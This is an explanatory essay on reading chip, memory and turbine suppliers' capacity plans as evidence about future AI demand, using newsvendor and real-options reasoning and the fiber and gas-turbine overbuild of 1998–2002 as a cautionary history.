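# Supply-chain capacity planning as evidence about AI progress

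## How a capacity decision can reveal a forecast

Capacity planning means deciding how much a company should be able to produce some years from now, and paying for the factories, machines or power plants it will need. Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models on specialized chips made in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars, and the largest data centers draw as much power as a city. Chip foundries, memory makers, equipment makers, gas turbine makers and electric utilities all have to commit money well before anyone knows how much demand for AI there will be.

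Suppliers' capacity commitments are useful to forecasters for two reasons. First, they offer evidence of what suppliers expect. A company that spends a billion dollars on a factory is acting on some view of the future, and an outsider can try to infer that view from the spending. *Revealed belief* here means the expectation about future demand that would make a firm's actual spending or contract sensible. Second, these commitments affect how many chips can be made. Whatever a chipmaker believed in 2023, a factory it never built can't supply chips for running models in 2026. A plan can therefore help forecast supply even when it is a poor guide to what the firm believes.

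### From the lab to the power plant

An AI lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic that wants more computing power usually turns to a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud companies (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta). The hyperscaler pays for the new capacity through capital expenditure, or capex, which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, machines and chips. The first lead time, meaning the time between a decision to add capacity and its first useful output, is the data center's. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts it at one to two years for data centers in general and about two years for a site of a gigawatt or more, not counting time spent debugging a new generation of chips. But in 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI took only about four months to turn an empty factory in Memphis into a working AI data center.

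Between 60 and 70 cents of the dollar go to chips. Much of that goes to chip designers, mainly Nvidia, for AI accelerators, the processors that train and run the models. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The leading foundry by a wide margin is TSMC of Taiwan. A wafer takes a few months to pass through a TSMC production line if one is free, but far longer if TSMC has to build the line first. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors in early 2026 that a new chip factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes him as saying that TSMC's planned 2026 spending would add almost nothing to that year's output and only a little to 2027's, and was aimed at 2028 and 2029.

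Each accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Three companies make nearly all HBM, and a new memory fab takes about as long to build as a new foundry fab. The hardest machine for either kind of fab to get is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tool, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV tools, and customers typically order them a year or more ahead.

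Power generation accounts for about seven cents of each dollar spent and has the longest lead time. Buyers of large gas turbines in 2025 faced waits of several years, and according to Dwarkesh Podcast, connecting a large new source of electricity to the American grid takes more than five years. Utilities, at the far end of the supply chain, plan for plants and power lines that last for decades.

Suppliers further up this chain have longer lead times and receive less of each dollar. Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that about $6 billion a year of TSMC's plant and machinery, depreciated over five years, supported some $200 billion of Nvidia revenue in 2025. At that rate, roughly two cents of the original dollar cover depreciation of the foundry's capital. Turbine makers also receive a small share. The three largest expected about $100 billion from gas turbines over five years, for around 100 gigawatts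 of generating capacity, and were investing some $5 billion a year across all their divisions. The companies that have to plan furthest ahead therefore receive the smallest share of AI spending, but a shortage of their comparatively cheap products can leave other companies' expensive chips idle.

Because growth compounds, a small error in a forecast growth rate can become a large error in capacity when a company has to plan years ahead. In an example from Dwarkesh Podcast, hyperscalers plan for AI investment to grow 30% a year for five years and then discover that they want 40%. By 2030, spending at the higher rate reaches $2 trillion a year and buys about 66 gigawatts of data centers, some 20 gigawatts more than they planned for. A firm with a two-year lead time can correct the error if it notices by 2028, but a supplier with a five-year lead time has to get the forecast right at the start.

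### Money, contracts and words

Suppliers disclose their expectations in several forms, and mistakes in capex cost them the most. Stratechery points out that nearly all of a foundry's costs are capex, so if demand fails to appear, the foundry loses the revenue but still bears the depreciation. Wei said that careless investment would be a "big disaster" for TSMC, and admitted to being very nervous about it. Land and an empty building make up a small part of the price of an advanced fab, and the machines make up most of it, so a firm can put up the building early and order the machines later, once it knows more. A new building is therefore weaker evidence of a firm's forecast than an order for machines. An announced budget is weaker still, since the board can cut it next quarter.

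Contracts vary more than capex does in how firmly they commit the buyer. A long-term agreement, meaning a supply contract that runs for several years, may commit the parties to little, depending on its prepayments and penalties. Under a take-or-pay clause, the buyer pays for the agreed volume whether or not it takes delivery, which is close to making the investment itself. A slot reservation, which is a paid place in a turbine maker's production queue but not yet a firm order, is a much weaker commitment because a buyer that walks away may lose little more than a deposit. A company's backlog is the total of orders it has accepted but not yet delivered, and two backlogs of the same size can represent very different commitments if one company's customers can cancel cheaply and the other's can't.

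Guidance, a company's own public forecast of its sales, spending or market, is the form that commits the company to the least. Managers who get it wrong lose some credibility, and the share price may fall. There is evidence that managers' optimism, added up across the whole market, predicts worse results. In *Manager sentiment and stock returns*, Jiang, Lee and colleagues built an index from the tone of companies' financial disclosures. After optimistic periods, investment grew faster, earnings surprises were lower and the stock market did worse. The index accounted for 9.75% of the variation in monthly market returns within the sample and 8.38% outside it, which is a lot for returns that are usually hard to predict. Since optimistic language and heavy investment tend to occur together, quite possibly because the same mood produces both, upbeat guidance adds less to the evidence from a large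 capex plan than it seems to.

### What the forecast is about

If an outsider can infer a belief from a supplier's capacity plan, it is a belief about the supplier's own orders. Those orders don't translate directly into total computing power, because chips improve, so the same money buys more computing each year, and because delivered chips can sit in a warehouse for lack of an electrical transformer. The link to AI capability is even less direct, because capability also depends on algorithms, data, and how labs divide their machines between training new models and serving customers. A memory maker has no special knowledge of those things. It could double its capacity for AI because it expects a billion people to keep using chatbots about as good as today's.

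Wei's account of how he set TSMC's budget fits this. He spent three or four months checking orders, talking to customers and their customers to establish that "my customers' demands are real." TSMC's capex is therefore partly secondhand evidence of the hyperscalers' own view of AI.

### The newsvendor rule, run backwards

Operations researchers have a standard model for a firm that must fix its capacity before it knows demand. The model takes its name from a newspaper seller who buys the day's papers in the morning and can neither restock at noon nor return the leftovers at night. Let Q be capacity and D demand. Let u be the profit the firm loses on each unit of demand it cannot serve, and o the loss on each unit of capacity that stands idle. One more unit of capacity gains u if demand turns out to exceed Q and costs o if it doesn't, so the firm keeps adding until the two expected amounts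 are equal:

u × P(D > Q) = o × P(D ≤ Q)

Since the two probabilities sum to one, this rearranges to

P(D ≤ Q) = u / (u + o)

The right-hand side is the critical ratio. A profit-maximizing firm adds capacity until the probability that demand will fall within capacity reaches this ratio. A firm that loses far more from shortages than from idle machines therefore builds well above its median demand forecast, while a firm in the opposite position deliberately builds below it.

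A forecaster wants to use the rule in reverse, to infer the supplier's belief about demand from Q. Suppose a supplier plans for 100 units and its forecast of demand is lognormal with a log standard deviation of 0.4, which means it sees about a two-in-three chance that demand will be between 67% and 149% of the median. Let u be 1.5 and o be 0.8. The critical ratio is then 1.5/2.3, or 0.65, so the supplier must believe there is a 65% chance that 100 units will be enough. On the log scale, that point is 0.39 standard deviations above the median. The median is therefore 100 × exp(−0.4 × 0.39), or about 86, so the supplier is building for more demand than it expects.

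Now suppose that unserved customers will wait because they have nowhere else to go. The firm still makes the sale, only later, so u falls to 0.3. The critical ratio drops to 0.27 and the implied median rises to about 127. The plan is still 100 units, but under these costs it reflects strong expected demand and a decision to make some customers wait, whereas under the first set it reflected a moderate forecast and a strong aversion to shortages.

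| Assumptions behind a plan for 100 units | Critical ratio | Implied median demand | Implied chance that demand exceeds 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unserved customers leave (u = 1.5, o = 0.8, log s.d. 0.4) | 0.65 | 86 | 2% |
| Unserved customers wait (u = 0.3, o = 0.8, log s.d. 0.4) | 0.27 | 127 | 13% |
| Customers leave, wider uncertainty (u = 1.5, o = 0.8, log s.d. 0.8) | 0.65 | 73 | 10% |
| Customers leave, but a buyer covers half the idle loss (u = 1.5, o = 0.4, log s.d. 0.4) | 0.79 | 72 | under 1% |

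Stratechery's article on TSMC shows this ambiguity. It takes the company's flat spending after the release of ChatGPT as a sign that TSMC doubted the excitement over AI, but it also argues that TSMC was being entirely rational, since idle fabs would mean years of losses while customers have no practical alternative supplier. The second argument weakens the first, because a foundry with low u and high o would hold back even if it fully believed in AI. The same reasoning supports Stratechery's proposed remedy, which is to make Intel or Samsung a credible rival. TSMC would then permanently lose any orders it couldn't fill. That would raise u, and TSMC would build more without changing its mind about AI.

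The third row of the table shows a different limit on what a capacity plan can reveal. Two suppliers can have the same costs and the same plan for 100 units while one puts the chance of demand above 200 at about one in sixty and the other puts it at one in ten. The plan fixes only a single point on the demand distribution. If a manager moved all the probability on demand of 110 to demand of 1,000, the best plan would not change. Much of the disagreement about AI is over the chance that demand becomes enormous because AI can do most jobs. A supplier who takes that possibility seriously may therefore build the same factory as one who has never thought about it.

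### The value of waiting

A turbine maker can usually wait until next year to decide, whereas the newsvendor has to decide in the morning. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) analyzes investments that are irreversible, have uncertain payoffs and can be delayed. A firm that builds now gives up the chance to decide later with better information, so a sensible firm counts the value of that chance as part of the cost of building.

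In a simple example, a plant costs 100, which the firm can't recover once it builds. In a year the firm will learn whether the plant is worth 180 or 60, which are equally likely. Building today has an expected profit of 120 − 100 = 20. If the firm waits and builds only if the plant is worth 180, it makes 80 half the time, which is 40 on average, or about 36 after discounting by a year at 10%. So it waits, even though it expects building today to be profitable. From outside, its flat budget looks the same as that of a firm that expects no growth in demand.

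It is less clear how strongly real companies behave this way. *The behavior of aggregate corporate investment* (Kothari, Lewellen and Warner, 2016) found that jumps in stock market volatility, a common proxy for uncertainty, had little effect on investment by American nonfinancial companies from 1952 to 2010. Investment growth slowed a little for a few quarters, but the effect turned positive after controlling for profits and stock returns. However, this result covers the whole economy, where most investments are smaller and pay back faster than a fab or a turbine plant. Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that at usual margins, factories that make electrical equipment for data centers are worth building only if AI demand lasts 10 to 30 years. The companies that would build them are old industrial firms with low margins, and they are wary after earlier booms. Waiting is most likely to have a large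 value for companies like these.

A customer can change the decision with money. In the plant example, a buyer could promise to pay the supplier 40 if the plant turns out to be worth only 60, provided that work starts now. The supplier would then lose nothing in the bad outcome, so building today would be worth 40 on average, compared with 36 from waiting. It would build now even though its estimate of the odds hadn't changed. The decision would instead show that the buyer was willing to take on an expected cost of 20 to get the plant a year sooner.

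The newsvendor rule leads to the same conclusion. A prepayment or a take-or-pay clause lowers o, the supplier's loss on idle capacity. In the last row of the table, the buyer covers half that loss, and a plan for 100 units implies a median of 72 instead of 86. If the buyer covers all of it, the critical ratio goes to one and the supplier will build whatever the buyer pays for. The plan then gives no information about the supplier's own view of demand, though it may give plenty about the buyer's.

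Such payments look affordable. If hyperscalers paid $200 billion instead of $100 billion for the next 100 gigawatts of turbines, Dwarkesh Podcast calculates, the extra would cover 20 years of the turbine makers' capex at current rates and raise power generation from about 7% to 14% of the cost of a data center. Even a buyer who was sure of demand might have reasons not to pay. A hyperscaler that finances a new turbine plant may find its rivals buying from the same plant, and money won't quickly produce skilled workers, which Dwarkesh Podcast thinks may become the most acute shortage of all. Still, when a buyer talks of boundless demand but won't underwrite its supplier's next factory, the refusal is some evidence that it is less sure of demand than it says.

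### How orders swell on the way up

Suppliers learn about demand mostly from orders, which exaggerate changes in demand. In the bullwhip effect, swings in orders grow as they pass up a supply chain from final buyers to distant suppliers. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (1997), by Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang, starts from cases such as Procter & Gamble's diapers, which babies use at a steady rate but distributors ordered unevenly. It traces the effect to four ordinary practices: updating forecasts from recent orders, ordering in batches, buying ahead when prices are low, and over-ordering in a shortage.

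Forecast updating alone can make orders swing much more than sales. Suppose a shop sells 100 units a month and keeps two months of expected sales in stock. One month it sells 110. It now expects to sell 110 a month, wants 220 in stock, has 90 left, and so orders 130. Its wholesaler follows the same rule. Having shipped 130, the wholesaler wants 260 in stock, has 70 left, and orders 190 from the factory. A 10% rise in sales has become a 90% rise in factory orders. Next month the shop again sells 110 and orders 110. The wholesaler, now overstocked, cuts its order to 70. Factory orders nearly doubled and then dropped by almost two thirds, although sales to the public never fell and everyone behaved reasonably. ASML and the turbine makers are in roughly the same position in their supply chains as the factory.

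Shortages give buyers another reason to exaggerate their orders. Suppose two buyers need 100 units each, and the supplier has 120 and divides them in proportion to orders. If both order what they need, each gets 60. If one orders 200 instead, it gets 80 and the other gets 40. Soon both order 200, and the supplier has orders for 400 units when the buyers need only 200. The extra orders disappear when new capacity arrives. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang gave the example of memory chips in the 1980s, when orders rose fast during a shortage because computer makers feared for their supply. Some ordered the same chips from several suppliers, planning to cancel all but the first order to arrive.

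In remarks collected by Stratechery, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta all told investors in late 2025 that demand for AI computing exceeded what they could supply. They may have been right, but buyers also gain most from overstating their needs during a shortage, so Wei's months of talks with his customers' customers look like the right precaution.

A supplier has good reason to discount a buyer's high forecast, even an honest one. *Contracting to Assure Supply* (2001), by Gérard Cachon and Martin Lariviere, models a manufacturer that depends on one supplier for a critical part and knows more about demand than the supplier does. The manufacturer gains from any extra capacity the supplier builds, so it is tempted to inflate its forecast. The supplier knows this, trusts the forecast less and builds too little, which leaves both worse off. A manufacturer with a high forecast can restore trust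 by accepting a contract term that a buyer with a low forecast would refuse. If an optimistic buyer expects to need 150 units and a pessimistic one expects to need 100, a promise to pay for at least 140 whatever happens costs the optimist very little on average, while the pessimist would expect to pay for 40 units it has no use for. If the extra capacity is worth less than that to the pessimist, only the optimist signs, so the supplier can infer which buyer it is dealing with. It could not infer this from a press release about the same 140 units, because either buyer could issue one.

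### Corporate investment as a predictor

All of this assumes that spending follows belief. Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer (2016), in *Expectations and Investment*, tested that assumption with a quarterly Duke University survey that asks chief financial officers of large American companies how much they expect earnings and capital spending to grow over the next 12 months. Over 56 quarters, each additional percentage point of expected earnings growth was associated with about 0.6 points more growth in both planned investment and actual investment over the following year. Planned and actual investment growth had a correlation of 0.78. The link between expected earnings and investment held after controlling for stock returns, credit spreads and measures of uncertainty, so it is fair to infer belief from spending at a horizon of one year.

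The beliefs themselves were less reliable, because CFOs were too optimistic after good years and too pessimistic after bad ones. When earnings relative to assets had risen by one percentage point, earnings growth over the next year slowed by about 12 points on average, but the CFOs expected it to slow by only about 3. Wall Street analysts made the same kind of error, and their forecasts of earnings growth had a correlation of 0.65 with the CFOs', so agreement between the two groups is weaker confirmation than it looks.

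*Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (Greenwood and Hanson, 2015) examines dry bulk shipping, which carries cargo such as grain and coal and where new ships arrive long after they are ordered. When ships were earning well, owners bid up the price of used vessels and ordered new ones, and the returns that followed were low. In the paper's model of this history, owners make two mistakes. They project a jump in demand too far forward, and they partly overlook that their competitors are ordering ships for the same reason. The second mistake matters for interpreting AI suppliers' capacity decisions, because a firm can be right about total demand and still overbuild if three others have the same idea. ASML can't make this mistake in EUV tools, where it has no competitors, but memory makers and turbine makers could, since they each have a few.

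Kothari and his coauthors found that investment across the whole economy follows past profits. An extra dollar of quarterly profit went with nearly an extra dollar of quarterly investment five quarters later. Total profits then fell by 3.1% in the five quarters after a spike in investment (the top 25% of cases) and grew by 22.9% after a deep cut (the bottom 25%), so naively reading capex plans as profit forecasts would have gotten the direction of profits roughly backwards. Kothari and colleagues suggest that managers tend to expand at the end of a boom, as profits peak, and to cut at the end of a recession, as profits start to recover.

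Arif and Lee (2014), in *Aggregate Investment and Investor Sentiment*, reached a similar conclusion from company accounts. High investment preceded low stock returns, earnings disappointments and slower economic growth, and the pattern in returns held in most developed countries. They treat total corporate investment as a measure of investor sentiment. *Sink or Swim* (2026), by the asset manager GMO, updates the test and finds a negative relation between investment and later stock returns in 20 of 23 developed markets. It takes this as a warning about the hyperscalers' spending on AI. GMO had a financial stake in that view, because it was betting against American technology shares and the Korean and Taiwanese markets.

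There are two reasons to be careful about applying that warning to fabs and turbine plants, which are capex. First, Arif and Lee use a much broader measure than capex. It adds research spending to the change in a company's net operating assets, so it includes acquisitions, inventories and write-downs. Second, Kothari and colleagues, who use capex alone, find that returns are weak for about two quarters, as the spending figures become public, and find little predictability after that. They conclude that the longer effect comes from the other items.

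The other reason is that low returns after firms plan heavy investment need not mean the firms were too optimistic. Li, Wang and Yu (2021), in *Aggregate expected investment growth and stock market returns*, estimated each firm's likely investment growth from data such as its cash flow, sales and past stock returns, and added up the estimates. High expected investment predicted low market returns, with an R-squared of 18.2% over the following year (14.4% out of sample). If excess optimism were the cause, earnings should then have fallen short of analysts' forecasts, but they found only weak signs of this. They favor a different explanation. When investors demand less compensation for risk, capital is cheaper and firms plan more projects, and returns are low afterwards because investors had accepted low returns. In newsvendor terms, cheaper capital lowers o, so a supplier builds more even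 if its view of demand hasn't changed.

Li and colleagues also compared how well an industry's stock returns were predicted by its own investment plans and by plans across the whole economy. The economy-wide plans predicted returns far better. That is discouraging for someone hoping to learn about AI from memory makers' budgets, though stock returns are a harsh test. Share prices may already reflect the good news in a budget by the time anyone can trade on it, and a supplier can forecast its orders correctly in a year when its shares do badly.

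## Optical fiber and gas turbines, 1998 to 2002: building for demand that did not come

Between 1998 and 2002, suppliers in two industries expanded for customers who then stopped buying. Corning, Lucent, JDS Uniphase and others added capacity for optical fiber and for the equipment that sends data through it, while GE, Siemens and other manufacturers did the same for gas turbines. These companies knew their products well and were spending their own money. If heavy investment by suppliers is good evidence about future demand, it should have been reliable in these two industries.

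### A number with one source

The best-known forecast of the fiber boom was that internet traffic doubled every 100 days, or more than 1,000% growth a year. It came from UUNET, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom and one of the largest carriers of internet traffic. *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (Dreazen, Wall Street Journal, 2002) traced the first formal mention to a 1997 white paper by the software company Inktomi, which credited UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. The US Commerce Department's *The Emerging Digital Economy* (Margherio, Henry et al., April 1998) printed the claim twice, once as UUNET's estimate and once as fact. For the second version it cited a telephone interview with someone at the research firm J.D. Power, as TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) pointed out. Dreazen concluded that WorldCom was the government's only source, in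 which case the report's two apparent sources were really one.

Others soon repeated the number. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the fiber carrier Level 3, cited it to financial analysts as proof that the supply of American fiber could not keep up with demand. AT&T's internet unit was telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year. A carrier that checked its forecast against those of a rival, an analyst and the government would have found that they all agreed, because they all came from UUNET.

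UUNET may not have meant to mislead anyone. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T's research laboratory, did the most to disprove the claim. In *Re*, a message to a network engineers' mailing list, Odlyzko (2010) wrote that UUNET's executives had mostly been describing the capacity of their own network. One exception was UUNET's chief operating officer, who told the Washington Post in September 2000 that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years. Once people confused network capacity with the traffic customers sent, the argument for building became circular. Other carriers took UUNET's construction as a measure of demand and built networks to meet it.

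The claim had also once been true. *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) reports that traffic grew about a hundredfold over 1995 and 1996, when web browsers and flat monthly fees brought in the general public. In 1997 growth fell back to about 100% a year, its rate in the early 1990s, and it stayed near there, but the industry assumed that the exceptional growth of 1995 and 1996 would continue indefinitely.

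Anyone could have used arithmetic to check the claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months and found it wrong. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko started from the 15 terabytes a month that the American backbone carried at the end of 1994, when the government still ran it and published statistics. Doubling every three months multiplies traffic by 16 each year, or by almost 17 million in six years. At that rate, traffic by the end of 2000 would have averaged about 1.5 million bits per second for every internet user in the world, around the clock. Most users had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits per second, and they were online for less than an hour a day.

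A second popular belief was that capacity creates its own demand. Jack Grubman, an influential telecom analyst at Salomon Smith Barney, compared bandwidth to an attic, which fills up however large it is. Odlyzko tested this on the transatlantic link of SWITCH, the Swiss academic network. When SWITCH tripled the link's capacity at the end of 1998, traffic grew faster briefly, then returned to its old pace. From May 1996 to February 2001, traffic rose by 88% a year and capacity by 165% a year, so the share of the link's capacity in use fell.

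### Five times the fiber, 500 times the capacity

A carrier that knew the internet's true growth rate could still have made a second mistake by applying that rate to its whole network. At the end of 1997 the internet used only a tenth of the bandwidth on American long-distance networks. Telephone calls and private corporate lines used nearly all the rest, and they grew much more slowly. The first two columns below give the shares and growth rates from Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, and the last column compounds the growth over four years.

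| Traffic on US long-distance networks | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size at end of 2001 (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Private lines and other corporate data | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

Total demand therefore grew about fourfold, which matches Odlyzko's estimate. If the internet part had doubled every 100 days, it would have grown about 25,000-fold, and the total about 2,500-fold.

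Carriers increased their long-distance fiber about fivefold over the same four years, which was close to the growth in demand. The glut might have been mild if each fiber had kept carrying what it carried in 1997. But equipment makers were improving wavelength-division multiplexing, which sends many colors of light through one fiber at once. The potential capacity of each fiber rose about a hundredfold, so that of the whole network rose about 500-fold. By 2002, a single fiber with the best equipment could carry 800 gigabits per second, while all the traffic on American internet backbones averaged roughly 300.

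The fiber makers were hurt by a traffic forecast that was far too high and by progress in a neighboring part of their supply chain. A forecast of AI demand in chips or gigawatts can likewise be too high if the work done per chip or per watt improves faster than the forecaster assumed.

Most of the new fiber stayed dark, meaning that no one was sending light through it. In mid-2001 Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported that companies had laid 100 million miles of fiber around the world in two years, for $35 billion, and that 5% of the fiber in the ground was active. A year later Dreazen cited an estimate of 2.7% for the United States. These percentages overstate the mistake somewhat, because a sensible carrier lays many spare strands while the trench is open. Burying cable in a city could cost $1 million a mile or more, according to The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic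 lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002), and the glass is a small part of that. Prices are better evidence of a glut. The price of bandwidth fell by an average of 65% a year in the two years before Dreazen wrote, and most of the long-haul carriers went bankrupt.

More than a dozen companies had built such networks. Even if they had forecast total traffic correctly, they could not all have won the share they were planning for. Greenwood and Hanson found the same mistake among shipowners.

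### The engineers who knew

In 2010 Andrew Odlyzko asked the same engineers' mailing list what its members had believed during the boom. According to his summary of the replies, newcomers and people at small internet providers had tended to take the 100-day claim seriously because their own traffic was sometimes growing very fast. Veterans at large networks could see the traffic that UUNET exchanged with them and heard from equipment vendors about deliveries, and by the late 1990s they were sure the claim was false.

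They mostly kept this to themselves. Some didn't want to embarrass a colleague in front of outsiders. Executives at Genuity, a large internet carrier, decided not to speak up because customers might conclude that the company was losing market share. The claim was also useful inside companies, because few people question an expansion plan when they believe the internet is growing explosively. At the peak, marketing staff at one large carrier demanded that the engineers plan for twice the capacity the engineers thought necessary.

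AT&T's own researchers had published the correct growth rate in 1998, but the managers of its internet unit hadn't heard of the work until customers asked about the discrepancy. Odlyzko met the managers at the end of 2000 and persuaded them that internet traffic was only doubling each year. AT&T's own internet traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so its market share was doubling, though they had believed it was shrinking. Many of them seemed disappointed. They had believed in the faster growth, and saying that AT&T was losing ground had helped them get money from the corporation.

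This is a serious problem for anyone who treats capital spending as evidence of what a company believes. A budget reflects the views of the people who control it and the arguments their subordinates used to persuade them, and the best-informed employees may disagree with it completely. An outsider would have learned more from AT&T researchers' papers than from the company's spending.

### Corning builds into the peak

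Corning was the largest maker of optical fiber. In February 2000 its board approved $750 million to expand fiber production, meant to raise capacity by more than 50% over several years (Photonics Online, *Corning to Increase Fiber Manufacturing Capacity by 50% with $750 Million Investment*, 2000). By December it had announced expansions worth $1.25 billion for the year, including a new factory in Oklahoma City (Site Selection, 2000). The figures below come from Corning's *2002 Form 10-K* (2003) and cover the whole company, including products such as display glass and laboratory equipment.

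| Year | Sales ($ million) | Capex ($ million) | Capex as share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 3,687 | 723 | 20% |
| 1999 | 4,586 | 748 | 16% |
| 2000 | 6,920 | 1,485 | 21% |
| 2001 | 6,047 | 1,741 | 29% |
| 2002 | 3,164 | 357 | 11% |

Capex peaked a year after sales did. Corning had planned to spend more in 2001, about $2.5 billion, but cut the plan as orders fell. Its fiber and cable volume rose about 30% in the first half of 2001 and fell about 50% in the second half. Corning canceled the Oklahoma City factory when it was less than a tenth built, and in 2002 it mothballed its newest fiber plant, in Concord, North Carolina. MIT Technology Review's *Cleaning Up* later reported that one of the five fiber factories from 2000 was still open.

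Nothing in the February 2000 plan suggests that Corning believed in growth of 1,000% a year. The plan called for 50% more capacity over several years, a fairly modest response to sales that were rising by half in a single year. The exaggerated forecast reached Corning through its customers' orders, which were real at the time. This is more worrying for a forecaster than recklessness by Corning's managers would be, because a supplier can plan cautiously from its orders and still repeat its customers' error. Talking to its customers' customers, as C.C. Wei does, would have helped Corning only if someone in the supply chain had measured the traffic.

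The largest write-downs were mostly for acquisitions, not factories. In 2001 Corning wrote off about $4.8 billion on two optical-component makers it had bought the year before. Most of that was goodwill, the part of a purchase price above the value of the identifiable assets. JDS Uniphase, which made lasers and other optical components, lost about $56 billion in its fiscal year 2001, nearly all of it from goodwill on acquisitions it had paid for with its own highly priced shares. Paying with overvalued shares costs a company less than paying the same amount in cash, so such a purchase is much weaker evidence of what managers believed than the same amount spent on machines.

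### Lending customers the money

Equipment makers also kept orders coming through vendor financing, in which a supplier lends customers the money to buy its products. A new telephone company with little revenue could, for example, borrow from Lucent to buy Lucent's switches. Lucent would ship the switches and might record the sale at once, but if the customer failed, Lucent would be left with a bad loan and used switches.

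CFO magazine reported that Lucent had $7.2 billion in commitments to finance customers in March 2000, about 19% of its sales in the previous fiscal year. Nortel, its Canadian rival, had $4.1 billion of such commitments at the end of 2000, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*. In *Vendor finance*, Peterson counted industrial companies among the biggest and most reckless lenders of the boom.

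This lending looked like good business because a supplier could profit even if many of its borrowers failed. Suppose a supplier makes equipment for 60, sells it for 100, and lends the customer the whole price. If a failed customer's assets bring in 14% of the loan, the supplier breaks even when a little over half its borrowers survive. The 14% comes from one default: Nortel extended $150 million in credit to NETtel Communications, which went bankrupt in October 2000, and the best offer for all of NETtel's assets was $21.4 million. A supplier with 50 unrelated borrowers could set aside money for the expected losses and still profit. But these borrowers had all raised money on the same traffic forecast, so they failed together, and their used equipment came onto the market at the same time.

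Vendor financing removes most of an order's value as evidence for a forecaster. Unlike a customer who prepays, one who borrows the full price from the supplier does well if demand appears and can walk away if it doesn't, so it may order a lot even with little confidence in demand. The supplier then treats its full order book as evidence of demand and builds another factory, even though its own lending created some of those orders.

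Lucent went further with the wireless carrier Winstar. CFO magazine reported that a bankruptcy judge found Lucent had used Winstar to prop up its own revenue when it was under pressure to report higher sales in 2000. In a separate case, the SEC (2005), the American securities regulator, alleged that Lucent employees had falsified documents and hidden side agreements with customers. Few suppliers did anything like this, but an outsider couldn't have told from Lucent's sales figures in 2000 which sales were sound.

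### Gas turbines and the coal-fired internet

The turbine boom had less to do with the internet. In the 1990s American states and federal regulators opened electricity generation to competition, natural gas was cheap, and new gas plants were efficient and quick to build. Independent companies such as Calpine, Mirant and NRG ordered turbines in bulk, often for plants that had no long-term contract to sell their power. GE, Siemens and their competitors greatly expanded their factories. American companies installed well over 200 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in the decade from 2000, most of it in the first few years.

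In *Dig More Coal*, a May 1999 Forbes article, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity, and that within a decade the digital economy could be using half the grid's output. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the underlying estimates, which Mills had published separately. Mills had assumed that a personal computer and its accessories drew about a kilowatt, several times the measured figure. After this and similar corrections, the internet's share came to around 1%. In 2001 the laboratory published a fuller count, which put all the country's office and network equipment, including equipment not used for the internet, at about 2% of electricity use.

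The false starting point made the forecast seem less extreme than it was. To reach 50% of the grid's power in ten years, the internet's power use would have to outgrow the grid by about 20% a year if it started at 8%, but by nearly 50% a year if it started at 1%. Huber and Mills also gave too little weight to efficiency, which improved as laptops and flat screens replaced bulkier machines. Still, analysts and politicians repeated the 8% figure, and the California power shortages of 2000 and 2001 made it easier to believe. Turbine buyers probably used it more to justify their orders than to decide on them, since deregulation and cheap gas had already given them a reason to buy.

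Electricity use in the United States then stayed flat or grew slowly for more than 20 years. According to Dwarkesh Podcast, the turbine makers were left with huge overcapacity that almost bankrupted them. That is too strong for GE, a conglomerate that could absorb the slump. The French company Alstom did need a state rescue in 2003, but defective turbines were also to blame.

Turbine sales fell much further than electricity demand because customers buy turbines to add capacity, and they need little new capacity when demand grows slowly. Suppose a country needs 18 gigawatts of new plants a year to cover growth and replace old ones. Its power companies expect faster growth and install 60 gigawatts a year for three years. They end up with 126 gigawatts more than they need, so a turbine factory could then go seven years without an order from that country, even though electricity use rose every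 year.

The buyers were also financially weak. Enron's bankruptcy in December 2001 made lenders wary of the whole independent power business, and companies that had reserved turbines years ahead canceled or postponed them. Mirant and NRG went bankrupt in 2003 and Calpine in 2005. GE collected cancellation fees under many of its contracts, which reduced the financial damage but didn't give its factories work. A backlog is reliable only if the customers can pay, and these customers had all borrowed against the same expectation of high power prices.

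### Early or wrong?

A good defense of the fiber suppliers is that internet traffic did grow quickly. It was still close to doubling every year when the suppliers collapsed, and Odlyzko estimated that American backbones carried about 30 times as much at the end of 2002 as at the end of 1997. In another set of slides, he noted that total revenue from telecom services was still rising and that the real crash was among suppliers. On this view, companies like Corning were right about the technology but misjudged when the world would need so much of it.

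The reply is correct as far as it goes, but the error in timing was very large. By the end of 2001, potential capacity had grown about 125 times more than demand since 1997. All traffic would have needed seven years to catch up if it had doubled every year, and about 14 if it had grown 40% a year, the rate Vint Cerf of WorldCom expected for internet traffic in 2003. Meanwhile bandwidth prices were falling by 65% a year, so capacity that sat idle for two years would sell for about an eighth of its original price. Few companies with large debts can wait that long, and the companies that bought the networks out of bankruptcy got much of the benefit.

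Suppliers misjudged the timing of demand even after the crash. In May 2002, *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002) described manufacturers and their trade association predicting a capacity shortage soon, while Wall Street expected the glut to last for years. Wall Street was closer to right, though it had been just as wrong two years earlier, when analysts like Grubman were recommending the carriers' shares.

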